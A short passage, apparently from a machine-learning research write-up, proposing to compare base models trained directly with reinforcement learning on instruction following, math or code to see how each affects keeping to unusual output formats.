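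Six of the other models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without SFT or DPO. One was trained on instruction following and others on math or code. Testing these models and the base model on the same unusual formats, with the same solved examples, would show what reinforcement learning does without earlier fine-tuning. If a math model got worse at keeping to a format while the instruction-following model improved, the tasks and rewards would explain the difference, since both models had the same kind of training.
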